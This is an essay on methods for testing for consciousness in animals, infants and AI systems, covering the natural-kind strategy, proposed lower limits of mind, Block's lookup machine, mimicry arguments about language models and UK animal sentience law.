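Bayne and Shea, in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds* (2020), think researchers can escape the circle by treating experience as a *natural kind*, a group of features that occur together for a single underlying reason. Their model is hepatitis, which doctors once diagnosed from yellow skin, fever and an examination of the abdomen. Doctors noticed that some cases spread in outbreaks, while others took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of infection. Researchers looked for the cause of each pattern and found different viruses. Doctors still notice yellow skin, but they trust a test for the virus over the symptoms when the two disagree.

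For experience, the strategy has four steps:

1. List the features that seem to go with experience in people, such as report, deliberate action, memory for events, and learning that one thing predicts another.
2. Find out whether these features come and go together, for example as people fall asleep or look at pictures too brief to see.
3. If they do, look for the mechanism that explains why.
4. Look for that mechanism in creatures that lack some of the features.

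Bayne, Seth and colleagues compare this process with the history of the thermometer. People first trusted thermometers because the readings matched what anyone could feel, for example, that boiling water is hotter than ice. Later they trusted the thermometer even when it disagreed with their hands. Similarly, researchers could use reports to find the mechanism and then, in some cases, stop treating reports as decisive.

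Under this proposal, researchers would extend tests gradually, starting with adults who can report and moving to sleepers, brain-injured patients and infants before animals very unlike us. They would compare several tests at each stage, since different tests are less likely to go wrong in the same way. However, it isn't obvious who should come after adults. A newborn is closer to us than an adult octopus in ancestry and brain structure, but the octopus may be closer in what it can do.

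Tests will sometimes disagree. Suppose a patient imagines tennis on request, but her brain shows no sign that she is following the story of a film. To use invented numbers, say that conscious patients pass the tennis test 40 per cent of the time and the film test 60 per cent of the time, while unconscious ones pass them 1 and 5 per cent of the time. If the odds were even beforehand, and the tests err independently, the probability that she is conscious is

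(0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.95) = 0.94

So the film test probably missed her. Nobody could confidently estimate these numbers for a crab, and the strategy is meant to provide better estimates.

### Objections to the strategy

Carruthers objects that "experience" isn't a word for a hidden kind. People used "water" for whatever the stuff in lakes and rivers really was, which turned out to be H₂O. But he says that when someone thinks about her own toothache, she means only the way it feels. Bayne and Shea reply that the way it feels could itself be a natural kind, whatever she intends. Their reply answers his point about words, but not his further claim that our idea of experience doesn't settle how closely an animal's brain must match ours for it to have experience.

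Another objection, similar to a view Philip Goff holds, is that a person in pain already knows what pain is, so pain has no hidden nature left to discover. Bayne and Shea agree that nothing about how a pain feels is hidden from the person who has it, but they distinguish having a pain from knowing facts about what pain consists in. They know of only one substantial fact that anyone claims to have learned by being in pain, that pain is bad, and this could be true whether or not pain is a natural kind.

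The philosopher Ian Phillips doubts that the strategy can get started, because researchers who begin with different lists of features may find different clusters. Bayne and Shea answer that the lists overlap considerably and grow as research continues, so groups that start with different lists may still converge, though they admit this isn't guaranteed.

A more serious difficulty is that we usually count a person as having experienced something only if she can report it, remember it or act on it. If people also have brief experiences that never reach the systems for doing these things, researchers will have classed them as unconscious, and the mechanism they find may be the one that makes information available for use. Finding two clusters where they expected one would be a hint that experience and availability can occur separately, but they would still need a reason to say which cluster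 corresponded to experience.

The strategy also begins with human beings, so researchers who use it could mistake a human peculiarity for something every conscious creature must have. Bayne and Shea compare this with nitrogen. Every sample studied at ordinary temperatures was a gas, but nitrogen can also be a liquid, and chemists know this because they understand what makes it a gas at those temperatures. If researchers understood how some way of processing information produced the features on their list, they could check whether an octopus processed information in the same way with different nerve cells. If they found only that certain loops in mammalian brains go with experience, they would have a good test for mammals but would not know what to conclude about octopuses.

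A mechanism that produces experience in human adults should be a good guide to experience in babies, even if we can learn little from it about crabs. It would be strange if babies had experience through one mechanism, which was then replaced by another as they grew up.

### Two proposed lower limits

Without an agreed mechanism, some writers have proposed an ability that marks the lower limit of mind. Tyler Burge proposed one for representation in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), and the biologists Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka proposed one for experience in *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019).

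Burge's limit is *perceptual constancy*, the ability to pick out the same property of a thing despite large changes in how it stimulates the senses. For example, a plate seen from the side still looks round, even though it casts an oval image on the eye. Burge thinks that a creature without this ability only reacts to what happens at its surface and represents nothing beyond it. Perception in his sense need not be conscious, and it does not amount to belief.

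Ginsburg and Jablonka's limit is *unlimited associative learning*. As Bayne and colleagues describe it, an animal with this ability can learn about new combinations of features, connect events that are separated in time, and reverse what it has learned when circumstances change. It can also use something it has learned about as the basis for learning about something else. The argument is roughly this:

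1. To learn in this open-ended way, an animal must, among other things, combine features into a single percept, select what to attend to, hold information over time, assign value to things, and tell its own movements from events outside it.
2. An animal that does all of this has experience.
3. So an animal that learns in this way has experience.

Someone who thinks experience depends on something else, such as thoughts about one's own states, will deny that these abilities are enough.

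| | Perceptual constancy | Unlimited associative learning |
|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | No: it reacts to chemicals touching its surface | No: it has a memory lasting seconds but doesn't learn new combinations |
| Plant | No: a shoot bends according to the light on its two sides | No: even simple association is in doubt |
| Bee | Yes: it recognises a colour under different lighting | Probably: bees have shown the main components |

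The bacterium is less simple than the table suggests. *E. coli* swims straight for a moment, then tumbles and heads in a random direction. It tumbles less often if the concentration of food has risen in the last few seconds, so it generally drifts towards the food. It also adjusts to the background concentration, so it responds in the same way to similar proportional rises in weak and strong solutions. This looks a little like constancy. Burge can answer that the bacterium still doesn't distinguish anything about the source of the food from the chemicals touching it. That seems right, but it makes his limit depend on what a response is *about*, which is harder to observe than whether the response stays the same.

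Plants can also keep track of recent events. A Venus flytrap usually closes only when something touches its hairs twice within about twenty seconds. In 2016 Monica Gagliano and colleagues reported that pea seedlings had learned to grow towards a breeze that signalled where light would appear. Kasey Markel repeated the experiment with more plants in 2020 and found no such learning. Even if the original result were correct, it would fall well short of what Ginsburg and Jablonka require.

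Bees pass both tests on most accounts. Researchers have trained honeybees to expect sugar after either of two smells but not after the mixture, a pattern that can't be learned by adding up what each smell predicts. Their constancy is uneven, though. When Mandyam Srinivasan and colleagues made bees fly six metres down a narrow patterned tunnel, the bees danced as if the food were nearly 200 metres away. They had apparently measured the flight by how fast the walls moved past. This may show that a bee perceives colours but merely registers how much scenery has gone by. It doesn't show that bees perceive nothing, since people have illusions of distance too.

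Newborn babies appear to have some size constancy, but they have not shown most of the learning that Ginsburg and Jablonka describe. Few people would infer from this that newborns feel nothing. As Ginsburg and Jablonka intended, their proposal works better as evidence of experience than as evidence of its absence.

### The burden of proof

For many animals, there is little evidence for or against consciousness, so conclusions depend on one's starting assumption. The philosopher Kristin Andrews proposed in 2024 that scientists should assume from the start that all animals are conscious. She pointed out that even the worm *C. elegans* has several of the markers researchers use to identify consciousness. Researchers could accept that the worm is conscious, give up those particular markers, or stop using markers to decide which animals are conscious. Andrews chose the last option because she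 thought that only a well-supported theory could settle the question, and that scientists would reach one sooner by studying *how* different animals are conscious. *All animals are conscious in their own way* contrasts the same assumption with the use of markers.

Those who demand positive evidence say that scientists should not accept that something exists until they have reason to. They can add that if all animals count as conscious from the outset, researchers cannot learn what experience depends on by comparing animals that have it with animals that lack it. Andrews could reply that researchers can still compare conscious and unconscious processes within one animal, as Ben-Haim and colleagues tried to do with monkeys and brief cues. But that comparison needs an animal with a fairly wide range of behaviour, and it is hard to see how anyone would run it on an animal such as a sponge.

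The demand for evidence also has a weakness, because failing to refute a hypothesis does not show that it is true. A scientist who starts from the hypothesis that crabs feel nothing may fail to refute it only because her experiment was poor, or because she did none. Presuming that animals have experience, or that they lack it, is an assumption rather than a finding, and we need not make the same one for every animal. The burden of proof matters less if we assign probabilities instead of answering yes or no. We can give a mouse a high probability of experience because it is closely related to us, give a sponge a very low one because it has no nerves, and change both as evidence comes in.

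The New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, which Andrews helped to organise in April 2024, claims strong scientific support for experience in other mammals and in birds. For all other vertebrates and many invertebrates, including octopuses, crabs and insects, it claims "at least a realistic possibility". It doesn't assume that all animals are conscious, but it states that ignoring a realistic possibility of experience is irresponsible in decisions that affect the animal. The declaration gives no number for "realistic", so two people could both sign it while disagreeing about how likely it is that a bee feels anything. Nearly 600 academics have signed. Their signatures are useful evidence that experts consider the possibility respectable, but they add no experimental evidence that these animals are conscious.

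### A machine that looks up every reply

All of these proposals use behaviour as evidence of something else. Another view is that behaving intelligently in enough situations is all there is to being intelligent. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine to refute this view in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981).

Block imagined a machine whose programmers had stored every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. Each time a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The judge would think she was talking to an intelligent person. But the machine only looks up its replies, so Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence was the programmers'.

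Nobody could build Block's machine. If a judge could choose among just 100 remarks at each turn and spoke 50 times, the machine would need 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, replies for the last turn alone. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Block only needed the machine to be possible in principle, because he was arguing against a claim about what intelligence is. If the machine could exist and would not be intelligent, then intelligence also depends on how a creature produces its behaviour.

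A hypothetical machine could act as if it remembered without remembering anything. This possibility counts against the view that belief is nothing but a set of dispositions to behave, but it hardly weakens the case for belief in dogs. Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) point out in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that such machines could never evolve. The obvious way for an animal to act reliably as if it remembers is to have a memory, so a dog that finds a bone it buried last week almost certainly remembers something.

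*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) argues that we believe other people are conscious because of how they behave and interact with us, so consistency requires us to believe the same of a machine that behaves indistinguishably. On this view, anyone who refuses is relying on a metaphysical commitment that goes beyond the evidence. But how a machine produces its replies is also part of the evidence. If I opened up Block's machine and found that it took its replies from a list, I would have learned an ordinary fact about it, as Pfungst did when he found that Clever Hans was watching his questioners.

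### Language models

Developers first train language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on a vast amount of human writing to produce text that resembles it. The trained models can describe a headache or a fear of death as fluently as a person can. These descriptions might be reports of a model's own experiences, or they might only be sentences of the kind that people write.

Schwitzgebel and Pober give a reason for doubt that doesn't depend on any theory of consciousness. The viceroy butterfly looks like the monarch, which is poisonous. The monarch's colours are a sign of poison, but the viceroy has similar colours because of how birds react to them, so its colours alone are no reason to think it poisonous. (It might be, all the same.) The argument about machines runs:

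1. When something has a feature because that feature resembles a sign in something else, and because of how an audience takes that sign, the feature alone is not good evidence of what the sign normally indicates.
2. Language models produce humanlike text because developers modelled it on human text, for people to read as meaningful.
3. So their humanlike text alone is not good evidence that they are conscious.

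They contrast this with intelligent aliens. Suppose that creatures that communicate, cooperate and pursue goals in complex ways have evolved at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies. If only humans among them were conscious, we would be extraordinarily lucky, and astronomers have learned not to assume that we occupy a special place. So we should presume that an alien that climbs out of a spaceship and greets us is conscious, but a robot designed to give the same greeting doesn't warrant that presumption.

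One might object that only a conscious being could wonder about its luck, so we should expect to find ourselves among the conscious beings however few they are. Schwitzgebel and Pober answer by counting as observers all creatures that behave in these sophisticated ways, whether or not they are conscious. This preserves the argument, though someone who thinks observing requires experience would reject this count. The point about imitation is more secure, because it applies the familiar principle that behaviour is weak evidence of a mind when something else already explains it. But it gives no reason to think that a language model lacks experience. It also weakens as developers reward models for correct answers and completed tasks, since imitation of human text then explains less of their behaviour.

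A report of experience would be better evidence if it came from a system that had not learned from people how to talk about experience. Bayne and colleagues describe a test that a closed-off system passes if it seems to understand and use ideas about inner experience spontaneously. Ordinary language models cannot take this test because they have learned from too much human writing. Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of lying. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The New AI Consciousness Paper*, one such study found signs of honesty when models claimed to be conscious and signs of lying when they denied it, but this too could result from copying human text.

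Patrick Butlin and colleagues examine how a system works instead of relying on its reports. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) derives indicators from scientific theories of consciousness and uses them to adjust the probability that a particular system is conscious. One indicator, from global workspace theory, is a store of limited capacity whose contents are available to all the system's other parts. Finding such a store raises the probability somewhat, to the extent that the theory is credible.

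This approach avoids the problem of imitation, because producing fluent text does not give a system a workspace. But *Methodological issues in consciousness research* objects that different theories can give opposite verdicts on the same machine, and that choosing among them without an argument makes the verdict arbitrary. Butlin and colleagues can avoid choosing by spreading their confidence over several theories. It is harder to decide how much confidence to place in an assumption many of these theories share, that the right computation is enough for experience regardless of what carries it out. Schwitzgebel and Pober have argued together that experience does not need our particular biology, but Schwitzgebel notes in *New Paper in Draft* that they disagree about whether this extends to computer chips.

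### Believing and protecting

We can protect an animal without believing that it has experience. A captain who thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a swimmer is in the water ahead doesn't believe anyone is there, but she should still slow down. Now suppose a cook is about to boil a thousand crabs and thinks there is a one in five chance that crabs feel pain. Either all of them will suffer or none will, and he doesn't know which. If stunning them first costs a few pence each, he has good reason to do it, even though he thinks they probably feel nothing.

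The purpose of a test also affects which mistakes are acceptable. Someone who wants to prevent suffering will prefer a sensitive test that misses few conscious animals, even if it often gives false positives. A scientist using animals to test a theory has more reason to worry about false positives. Protecting animals also burdens farmers, patients and researchers, so the mere possibility that an animal has experiences can't justify every protective measure.

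British law applies different standards in different Acts. The Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 recognises octopuses, crabs and their relatives as sentient, following the review that Birch led. But it mainly concerns whether ministers consider animal welfare when making policy. Other laws govern what people may do to animals, and they define "animal" differently. A scientist needs a licence for a painful experiment on an octopus, but not for one on a crab. The rules on killing cover crabs. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which forbids causing unnecessary suffering to the animals it protects, does not cover octopuses or crabs.

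The government's Animal Sentience Committee pointed out these inconsistencies in January 2026. On 26 November, 126 academics and professionals published an open letter asking ministers to remove them. Veit (2026), who signed the letter, reproduces it in *Breaking News*. The letter also asks for a clear procedure for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review of an animal's status. Ministers can already add animals to the 2022 Act, but nothing determines when they should consider it. The signatories are especially concerned about insects, which farmers now raise for food and animal feed, but they do not ask ministers to declare insects sentient. Starting a review could reasonably require much weaker evidence than concluding that a fly feels pain.
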